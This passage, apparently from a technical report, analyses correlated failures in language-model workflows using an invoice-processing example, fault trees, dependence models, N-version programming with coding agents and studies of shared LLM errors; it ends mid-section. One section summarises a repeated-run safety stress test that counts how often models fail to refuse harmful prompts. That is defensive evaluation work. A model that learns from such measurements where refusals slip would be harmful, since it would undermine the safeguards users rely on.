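The 1% in the example is invented, but errors that recur when a model is asked the same question again are well documented. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call them *self-consistent errors* in *Too Consistent to Detect*. When a model's answer at temperature zero was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

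Their questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If the same happened with invoices, rereading would lose most of its value as models improved. Suppose a better model made occasional misreadings on only 0.1% of runs but still always misread the same 1% of invoices. Its overall misreading rate would be 1.10%, and voting could remove at most 0.1 percentage points of that.

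Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
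|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The probabilities of the tokens in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because it measures variation between samples and Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having none. The other methods also got worse, which is more informative because the definition didn't require it. Adding a different model's internal activity improved the probe in every comparison on these errors, but whether different models fail independently needs separate evidence.

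The study's results may not apply to the invoice company, mainly because the tasks differ. Trivia questions test what a model remembers, and a misremembered fact is likely to come out the same way each time. Reading an amount from a page may produce a different mix of errors. The models in the study are also small or old by current standards. The company would do better to run a sample of its own invoices twice than to use the study's proportion.

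Later work has looked at models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of this reasoning by running two sizes of Qwen3 with it switched on and off. He drew eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, although several of the differences could be due to chance if taken alone. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 38% to 51% with the smaller model.

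Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On the same mathematics set, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain majority vote. A company that switched reasoning on could hope for fewer misreadings, but voting would probably correct a smaller share of those that remained.

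Two other results that Althoubi summarises are more worrying. Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from students' separate runs with no record of the exact model version. Bahuguna (2026) found that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions in the same set for one model and 65.7% for another. This is what we would expect from the voting table for questions that a model usually gets wrong.

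*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures consistency more broadly, as whether a model applies the same concept in the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark scores. This is only an association, but it is another reason to check answers even when a model is consistent.

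### A hundred runs of the same prompt

Hardware engineers sometimes expose a part to heat, vibration or high voltage so that its weaknesses show up sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) runs the same prompt many times, with sampling temperature as one of the stresses. It treats each run as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure and estimates that probability from the share of failed runs.

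Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, with 100 runs per prompt at a temperature of zero. A run counted as a failure if another model judged the response harmful, incoherent or not a clear refusal of a harmful request. Gemma 3N E4B failed on 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B on 7.8%. The two models had looked almost equally safe in a conventional test with three runs per prompt, where they scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1.

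Broadwater attributes the contrast to the small number of runs in the conventional test, but that can't fully explain it, because the expected average over the same 90 prompts is the same with three runs each as with 100. The conventional score also gives half credit for a response that is harmless but not a clear refusal, but applying that scoring to the results of the 100 runs gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the original scores. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging.

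The results for temperature are also mixed. In a preliminary test, Gemma's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at a temperature of zero to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main test, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8, and the rates of the other three models changed little. A temperature of zero is therefore not always the safest setting.

APST is good at estimating how often the model fails on a particular prompt, which is p(x) in the formula. If the model misreads an invoice on 1% of runs, the chance of seeing the error at least once is only 3% in three runs but 63% in 100.

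A measured failure rate estimates the failure rate in use only if the test prompts represent that use. Broadwater multiplies Gemma's rate by 100,000 queries to get about 19,500 expected failures, but this holds only for users who send those 90 prompts equally often. He says that the estimates are conditional on the operational profile tested, and that the method doesn't model correlated failures or changes over time. He also treats the runs as only approximately independent, because server conditions can affect several at once.

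The choice of prompts matters just as much for the invoice company. Suppose it can check 5,000 readings. If it runs 50 invoices 100 times each, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 belongs to the 1% that the model always misreads. In that case, the company would estimate a failure rate of about 1%, half the true figure. If it instead runs 5,000 different invoices once each, the sample should include about 50 that the model always misreads.

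## How is the failure rate of the whole workflow calculated?

The company's 2,000 monthly misreadings cost it money only if they get past both checks, and a defect in the rules can also cause a wrong payment. Fault-tree analysis combines the rates of these failures into one failure rate for the whole workflow. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, date the method to the early 1960s and list the US Federal Aviation Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies that require it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains the method. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 book as the leading technical source on how to do it.

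### Building the tree

An analyst begins with one unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The top event must be specific enough to keep the analysis manageable but general enough to avoid too narrow a view of the system. For the invoice company, the top event is a wrong payment. The 500 records a month that fail the schema don't belong in this tree, because they go to a clerk instead of the bank. They would matter in a separate tree for late payments.

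*Gates* connect the top event to the events below it. The event above an *OR gate* occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. The event above an *AND gate* occurs only if all of them do. The analyst stops at *basic events*, which the tree does not break down any further. Vesely and colleagues recommend stopping at failures for which data are available. In the invoice workflow, that gives four basic events:

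```
Wrong payment                                   [OR gate]
|
+-- A rule defect causes a wrong payment        0.005% of invoices
|
+-- A misread record reaches the payment code   [AND gate]
    |
    +-- The reading step misreads the invoice   2% of invoices
    +-- The fixed-rule checks miss it           20% of misreadings
    +-- The second model misses it              10% of misreadings
```

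In the lower branch, the payment code works correctly but acts on a wrong record. Vesely and colleagues call this a *command fault*, in which a component works properly but at the wrong time or place because another component gave it a wrong signal.

The next step is to find the *minimal cut sets*. Each is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, with no event that could be left out. In one of the handbook's examples, two pumps supply a reactor with water through a single valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. A sketch of the pipes is enough to find these, but finding the sets in a larger system takes systematic work.

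The invoice tree also has two minimal cut sets. A rule defect (D) is enough by itself. Otherwise, there must be a misreading (M), a miss by the fixed rules (R) and a miss by the second model (S). With + for "or" and · for "and", the top event is

T = D + M·R·S.

Writing the tree this way can expose a hidden weakness. Suppose that the reading step and the second model both work from the text that the scanning software produces, and let O stand for damage to an amount in that text. If the software turns €1,275.60 into 1,215.60, the reading step copies the wrong amount and the second model finds that the record agrees with the text. O can therefore take the place of both M and S:

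T = D + (M + O)·R·(S + O) = D + M·R·S + O·R.

The expression simplifies because O·O equals O, and combinations such as M·O add nothing when O alone is enough. The fixed rules are the only check left for damaged scans. If the second model received the original image instead, it might notice the damage.

Vesely and colleagues suggest a routine search for such shared causes. The analyst labels each basic event by features such as manufacturer, location and operator, then looks for cut sets in which all the events share a label. In an invoice workflow, useful labels might include the provider of the model, the version of the text it receives and the supplier database. A shared label doesn't prove that the failures will coincide, and deciding which cases matter is the hardest part of the work.

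### The total if failures are independent

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of their probabilities. For a misreading that passes both checks, this is

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0004,

or 40 invoices a month. Rule defects add 0.00005, or 5 invoices, for a total of 45 wrong payments.

Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets counts an invoice twice if it fails in both ways, but here that would happen only about once in 50 million invoices. Vesely and colleagues call this shortcut the rare-event approximation. The result is generally within 10% of the true value when it is below 0.1, and any error makes it too high.

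Independence is a much bigger assumption. It implies that the second model's conditional miss rate equals its overall miss rate of 10%, and nothing in the company's figures supports that.

Vesely and colleagues treat independence as the most favourable case. If every cut set in a tree needs at least two failures, they consider the calculated probability useful for comparing designs but not for estimating the actual failure rate, which may be considerably higher. The invoice tree has one single-event cut set, but it accounts for only 5 of the 45 wrong payments.

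### The same miss rates with a different total

Suppose that the second model misses 30% of the misreadings that the fixed rules let through. Then 120 of those 400 reach payment. The model's overall miss rate can still be 10%, as long as it does better on the misreadings that the fixed rules catch:

| | Second model catches | Second model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules catch | 1,520 | 80 | 1,600 |
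| Fixed rules miss | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The fixed rules still miss 400 of the 2,000 misreadings, and the second model still misses 200. Testing each check separately would give the same results as before, but the company would send 125 wrong payments a month instead of 45.

It could be worse still. Two checks cannot both miss more misreadings than either one misses alone, so the joint miss rate is at most the smaller of the two rates. There is a lower limit too, because two checks with very high miss rates must sometimes miss the same misreading. For miss rates a and b, the limits are the *Fréchet bounds*:

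max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b).

With a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 0.10. The single miss rates are the same in every row of this table:

| Overlap between the checks | Second model's miss rate on the 400 | Joint miss rate | Wrong payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 + 5 |
| Independent | 10% | 0.02 | 40 + 5 |
| Partial | 30% | 0.06 | 120 + 5 |
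| Complete | 50% | 0.10 | 200 + 5 |

The first row describes an ideal pair of checks, each catching everything the other misses. In the last row, the fixed rules miss every misreading that the second model misses. If only the two miss rates are known, the number of wrong payments could be anywhere from 5 to 205.

### Dependence at an OR gate

When failures share a cause, the failure rate at an AND gate goes up. At an OR gate it goes down, because

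P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term grows as the two failures coincide more often. The commuter's train and bus were each late on 20 days in 200. If the delays had been independent, at least one of them would have occurred on 38 days. Snow delayed both on 12 days, so there were only 28 days with any delay. The commuter needs both the train and the bus, so the overlap gives her ten fewer days with a delay. A neighbour who could take either one to work would be delayed only when both were late, which happened on 12 days instead of the 2 expected if the delays were independent.

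The same reasoning corrects a common calculation about long forms, which assumes that errors in different fields are independent. If a model gets each field right 99% of the time and a document has 20 fields, the calculation predicts that 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of documents will be fully right. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Toward Epistemic Stability* for ten items at 90% and get about 35%, but they present it only as a rough illustration because it assumes independence.

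A document is wrong if any of its fields is wrong, so the fields combine through an OR gate. Take 1,000 documents with 20 fields each. At 99% accuracy, 200 of the 20,000 fields are wrong. How many documents they spoil depends on how the errors are spread:

| Wrong fields in each affected document | Documents with an error | Documents fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80% |
| 4 | 50 | 95% |
| 20 | 10 | 99% |

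If bad scans tend to spoil several fields at once, more than 82% of documents will be fully right.

If the accuracy of each field is fixed, errors with a shared cause raise the share of documents that are fully right. Freeman and colleagues suggest that clustering can also push the share below the formula's result, as when one early mistake spoils everything that depends on it. But such a cascade makes more fields wrong, which lowers the accuracy of the fields themselves. The formula would be too optimistic if the 99% came from testing each field with everything before it already correct.

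The same problem arises in self-driving cars. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish *primary errors*, which originate in a stage itself, from *propagated errors*, which are triggered by bad input from an earlier stage. For example, fog may spoil a camera image, so that the object detector misses a car and the next stage gets the car's position wrong. Ignoring propagation can understate the risk that the whole system will fail. Records of real errors don't show which kind each one was, so Pan and colleagues introduced faults into a driving simulator at known times and modelled how they spread. Similarly, a company that tested its reading step only on clean text would miss the errors caused by bad scans.

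### Putting dependence into the calculation

The most direct method is to measure each miss rate on the cases that actually reach that check. Vesely and colleagues define the inputs to an AND gate in this way when one failure affects the next, so that each input is conditional on all the earlier ones. In the example with partial overlap,

P(wrong payment) = P(D) + P(M) × P(R given M) × P(S given M and R)
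= 0.00005 + 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.00125.

This method works whatever the reason for the overlap. But the company needs examples of misreadings that have passed the fixed rules, and these are scarce. If the rules reject no correct records, about 400 of the 97,900 records that pass are misread, or one in 245. The company would also have to remeasure the second model's conditional miss rate after any change to the fixed rules, because the change would alter which misreadings get through.

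Engineers with too little data on joint failures often use the *beta-factor model*. It suits similar components, so suppose that the company has two models read every invoice separately and each misreads 2%. A share β of each reader's failures has a cause that makes both readers fail. The rest occur independently. If each reader's failure rate is p, then

P(both misread) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β = 0.1, this is 0.002 + 0.018², or about 0.0023. Both readers would misread the same 232 or so invoices a month, compared with 40 if their failures were independent. Only a tenth of each reader's failures have a shared cause, but these account for 86% of the invoices that both misread. Halving both failure rates would cut the number of these invoices by about half, compared with three quarters if the failures were independent.

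Besides the failure rate, the model needs only β, which engineers can estimate from records of similar equipment failing together, or by expert judgement if there are no records. A value for pumps wouldn't apply to language models, so the invoice company would have to run both readers on the same invoices and count how often both fail. The simple version of the model assumes that a shared cause makes every reader fail, so a third reader would appear to make almost no difference to reliability.

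In practice, documents vary in difficulty, and a slightly blurred invoice might mislead one reader but not another. A model with a *shared latent factor* can represent this. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use one called a Gaussian copula to describe how language models fail on the same questions. For invoices, it would give each reader j a score on each invoice:

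Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j.

U is how easy the invoice is, which is the same for all readers, and ξ_j is whatever affects only reader j. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reader fails when its score falls below a threshold τ, set to match its measured failure rate. For a rate of 2%, the threshold is −2.05. ρ determines how strongly the scores are related. If ρ is 0, the readers are independent, and if it is 1, two readers with equal failure rates always fail together.

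For two readers,

P(both fail) = Φ₂(τ₁, τ₂; ρ),

where Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below their thresholds. Statistical software can calculate it. For the two readers at 2%, a ρ of 0.39 gives about the same result as a β of 0.1. A ρ of 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for pairs of models on true-or-false medical questions, gives about 0.0040, or 400 invoices a month. The method also works with unequal rates. For the company's two checks, a ρ of about 0.60 produces the 30% conditional miss rate in the example.

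Estimating ρ requires results from both components on the same inputs, with the correct answers known. Turkmen and colleagues counted how often each pair of models was wrong on the same question and solved for the ρ that gives this frequency. The fitted model was bound to match the pairs, so a better test was to predict how many of the twelve models would be wrong on the same question. Its predictions were close to the observed numbers. Data on pairs can therefore provide an estimate for larger groups, which is useful for a workflow with several checks.

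Applying the copula to invoices would take some care. The models in the study were wrong on about 17% to 34% of the questions, not 2%. For any ρ below 1, the copula makes the probability that one reader fails when another has failed approach zero as failures become rarer. A badly damaged scan would mislead both readers however rare such scans were, so the copula could understate how often both fail together. On the other hand, two readers can misread the same invoice as two different wrong amounts, which a workflow that compared them would detect. This can't happen with a true-or-false question, which has only one wrong answer.

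### Which number is most worth improving?

*Importance measures* show how much each part of the tree contributes to the top event. Vesely and colleagues define the importance of a cut set as its share of the top event's probability. The importance of a basic event is the combined share of all the cut sets that contain it.

If the invoice failures are independent, the rule defects have an importance of 5/45, or 11%. Misreadings, misses by the fixed rules and misses by the second model each have an importance of 40/45, or 89%, because they belong to the same cut set. Halving any one of these three rates would reduce wrong payments from 45 to 25 a month, while halving the rule defects would prevent only two or three wrong payments a month.

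When checks overlap, the three rates may not be equally good targets, because the benefit of an improvement depends on which misses it removes. In the example with 125 wrong payments, the second model misses 200 misreadings, and the fixed rules catch 80 of those anyway. If a new version of the model catches those 80 and is otherwise unchanged, its overall miss rate falls from 10% to 6%. That would look like clear progress in a test of the model alone, but the company still sends 125 wrong payments. If the new version instead catches 80 of the other 120, its overall miss rate also falls to 6%, but the wrong payments fall to 45.

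The second model's conditional miss rate is therefore a better target than its overall miss rate, and it is the most useful number to measure. Vesely and colleagues recommend trying a high and a low value for an uncertain input, and looking for better data only if the result changes significantly. In the independent case, doubling the rule defects raises the total from 45 to 50. Raising the conditional miss rate from 0% to 50%, its full possible range, raises the total from 5 to 205.

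Fewer misreadings would help no matter how much the checks overlap. Halving them would also halve the number that reach payment, provided the remaining ones were no harder to catch. The actual drop may be smaller, since Tan and colleagues found that errors that recur on every run stayed about as common as models grew.

The ranking could also change if the company measured failures by their cost. If each misreading that reaches payment cost €200 and each rule defect cost €10,000, 120 misreadings would cost €24,000 a month and 5 rule defects would cost €50,000.

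### What a fault tree leaves out

A fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event, and only those that the analyst considers credible. The formal definition that Nicoletti and colleagues use also excludes partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, because each basic event either happens or doesn't. In the invoice tree, an overpayment of €1 counts the same as one of €100,000.

The definition also rules out loops. If the fixed rules calculate a supplier's usual range from past payments, an unnoticed overpayment widens that range and makes the next overpayment more likely to pass. The 20% miss rate would gradually rise, but a tree with fixed probabilities cannot represent this feedback.

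*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and asks what each would do to the system. One example in the handbook has two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 0.001 probability of failure. If the system stopped only when both failed, and they failed independently, the probability of it stopping would be 0.000001. But a short circuit in either amplifier stops the system. Vesely and colleagues attribute 5% of failures to short circuits and cautiously assume that another 5%, from various causes, also stop the system. The probability that a single failure stops the system is then 2 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0002, which is 200 times as high.

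The second model in the invoice workflow can also reject a correct record, which takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time, or fail to reply. If the code sends invoices that get no reply to the queue, the failure is visible. But a programmer might have let payments continue while the model is unavailable. In that case, if the model failed to reply on 1% of invoices, about 4 of the 400 misreadings that pass the fixed rules would not get a second check.

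Even short gaps in availability can matter. Vesely and colleagues describe a system with a one-in-a-million chance of hardware failure each month. Operators switch it off for five minutes a month to test it, which makes it unavailable about one ten-thousandth of the time, a hundred times the contribution from hardware failures.

FMEA is less good at finding combinations of failures, because it usually considers failures one at a time. It can also turn into a form-filling exercise. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for years after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. NASA says it recognised the importance of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

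Some wrong payments occur even though every component works correctly. Suppose a supplier cancels an invoice by email after the workflow has read it but before the payment date. The model read the invoice correctly, and the rules and checks worked as intended. The workflow still pays the invoice because the cancellation went to a mailbox that the payment code never reads.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, looks for problems like this in the way a system is controlled. It has four steps:

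1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives each instruction, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, they ask whether it could cause harm if it were missing, given in the wrong circumstances, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for ways in which this could happen, including ways in which every component works as designed.

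For the instruction "pay this invoice", the third step would include paying after a cancellation. The diagram would then show that the payment code receives no information about cancellations. To fix this, the company could, for example, require a search for cancellations just before each payment. STPA doesn't produce a probability, so the company would still need the fault tree to calculate one. Once it had counted how often cancellations fail to reach the payment code, it could add that failure to the tree as a basic event.

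## Do learned components fail independently?

The company would send 5 wrong payments a month if its two checks never missed the same misreading, and 205 if they always missed the same ones. Software engineers faced a similar uncertainty in the 1970s, when Chen and Avižienis proposed *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and a vote decides the output. With three versions that each fail on 2% of inputs, a majority would fail on only 0.12% if the versions failed independently.

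### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee published the basic theory in 1985. To apply it to invoices, call a model together with its instructions a *reader*, and suppose that the company picks one at random from all the readers it might have used. Let θ(x) be the probability that this reader misreads invoice x. If the company picks two readers separately, the probability that both misread x is θ(x)². Averaged over the invoices that arrive, this gives

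P(both misread) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average over the operational profile, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between invoices. If two readers failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The variance is zero if every invoice is equally hard and positive otherwise, so when some invoices are harder than others, two separately chosen readers will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

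The effect can be large. Suppose that 95% of invoices are easy, with a misreading rate of 0.1%, and 5% are hard, with a rate of 38.1%. The average is the company's familiar 2%:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.381 = 0.02.

But the probability that both readers fail is

0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.381² = 0.0073.

The two readers would both misread about 726 invoices a month, 18 times the 40 expected if their errors were independent. If one reader misreads an invoice, the other has about a 36% chance of misreading it too, because the invoice is probably one of the hard ones.

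A third reader doesn't help much. If wrong readers always gave the same wrong value, a majority vote of three would be wrong on 1.62% of invoices. The company's misreadings would fall from 2,000 a month to about 1,625, compared with the 118 it might have expected if the readers failed independently.

The formula looks like the one for two runs of a single model, but θ(x) averages over all the readers the company might have picked. The formula therefore describes an average pair, and a particular pair can do better or worse.

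### Readers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that come from different methods. If one method gives readers with misreading probabilities θ_A(x) and another gives θ_B(x), then

P(both misread) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same invoices tend to be hard for both kinds of reader. If the invoices that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than independent readers would.

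Suppose that reader A has trouble with blurred scans and reader B with long invoices. Each kind makes up 5% of the post, with no overlap, and the rates are otherwise the same as before. Each reader still misreads 2% of invoices, but the number that both misread changes completely:

| Hard invoices | Misread by both, per month |
|---|---|
| The same 5% for both readers | 726 |
| Unrelated | 40 |
| A different 5% for each reader | 4 |

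This is the theoretical reason to make the readers differ deliberately, for example by giving one the scanned text and the other the original image. But we can't tell from the theory which differences matter. Two models from different companies could still have trouble with the same invoices.

### Twenty-seven programmers and 48 machine-written programs

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, as N-version programming assumes. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating, and ran the versions on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault, mostly in the geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

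In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs. They had each of 23 models attempt the program in three programming languages, and kept the 48 of 69 attempts that passed 200 trial inputs. Each program takes a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It fails on an input if any of its 241 output bits differs from a reference program's.

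The table shows on how many of the million inputs at least two programs failed.

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 115 | 429 |
| 18 in Python | 24 | 419 |
| 17 in Rust | 5 | 419 |
| 13 in Pascal | 3 | 419 |

The excess looks smallest for all 48 programs together because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs. Even if the programs had failed independently, its failures would often have coincided with another program's, and these overlaps make up about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences.

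The 419 inputs are nearly all the same in all three languages, since the total for all programs is only 429. Twenty-one programs had at least one failure, which makes 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That is possible only if 16 of the programs share the same set of failures.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to a single mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, although a circle whose diameter joins the two points farthest apart would contain all three.

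Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing whenever at least two of its programs failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of groups had none, compared with 56% of single programs. They present this as strong evidence that voting is useful.

Most of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures. In about a quarter of the groups, at least two members come from the 16 programs with identical failures, so the vote fails on the same inputs they do. Of the 48 programs, the 11 written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures. Choosing Codex would have worked better than voting, though nobody could have known that before the test.

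### How much of the promised gain does voting deliver?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used more varied tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then combined the rest into voting groups of three or five.

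The score compares the actual gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced. It is 1 if voting achieved all of that gain and 0 if voting did no better than the average member of the group.

| Solutions in the vote | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
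| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference and changing the prompt the least. Which models were combined also mattered a great deal. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three solutions and 69% with five. Even so, no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best pair.

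The comparison assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that differences in difficulty would make voting fall short even if the models had nothing else in common. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem in their analysis of shared failures by treating ordinary inputs and edge cases separately, but difficulty still varies somewhat within each group. The scores therefore measure how far voting falls short, but not how much of the shortfall comes from the models' shared habits.

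Failures that look different can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most of those solutions made the same mistake of looking only at totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. A company could similarly be wrong to conclude that two readers fail independently because they failed on different invoices in a small test.

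### From writing code to reading documents

A program's faults are there from the day it is written, whereas a language model interprets each invoice afresh. The closest equivalent to a program's specification is the prompt, which every model receives with every invoice. If the prompt asks for "the amount due" and the invoice shows both this month's charges and a total that includes last month's balance, several models could pick the same wrong amount, much as 16 programs chose the same wrong circle.

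The numbers are less likely to carry over. Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly at random, which is nothing like the mix of inputs a system receives in use. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that most solutions passed and problems that most failed, whereas most of a company's invoices are presumably easy. They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because each has a precise description and one correct behaviour. Invoices are often less clear. However, copying an amount from a page leaves less room for shared reasoning errors than designing an algorithm does.

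### Both wrong, or wrong with the same value

When a program compares two readers' records, a misreading by both gets through only if they return the same wrong value.

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The ORCA Benchmark* of models making different errors. They asked five models what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 gave the correct answer, $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 $53,906.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 $53,890.45. Because the three wrong answers were all different, the correct answer still had the most votes.

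*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The questions are multiple-choice, so they have fewer possible wrong answers than open-ended ones.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
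| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even after controlling for whether the same company made them. This may be because the questions good models get wrong tend to have one especially plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect, because two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

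In the example where two readers both misread 726 invoices, 436 wrong records would pass the comparison if the readers made the same error on 60% of them. At 42%, 305 would pass. The share for invoices could be lower or higher than this range. Two readers that guess at a smudged number will rarely guess the same one, since there are thousands of possible amounts. But if both miss the credit on the second page, both will return the total printed on the first.

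Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to reading documents. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared their ratings with a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human's ratings. If the human was unusually strict about a résumé, every model would seem to have made the same error.

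Identical errors also make one model a poor judge of another. Kim and colleagues took the best model from each company and used its answers as the key for scoring the other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Overall, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Some also greatly overrated models from their own company.

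The invoice company would have this problem if it used a strong model to estimate how often a cheaper reading step was wrong. The estimate would probably be too low, and the errors it left out would be the ones a second model is least able to catch.

### Does a vote beat the best model?

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%. If 15 models, each 75% accurate, made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions.

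Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a company that didn't know which model was best, though one that can test the models on its own documents would do better to pick the best one. The experiment counted every model's vote equally, and a vote among only the top few might have done better.

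At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which makes the models look more complementary than they are. A workflow can use the correct answer only if it can recognise which model has it. With four options per question, at least one of them could also fairly easily be right by luck.

Numerical estimates allow a more detailed analysis, because errors can be too high or too low and may cancel out. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that nobody can answer exactly, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They measured each error in powers of ten and divided it into three parts:

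error = overall bias of the model + bias on this question + variation in this answer.

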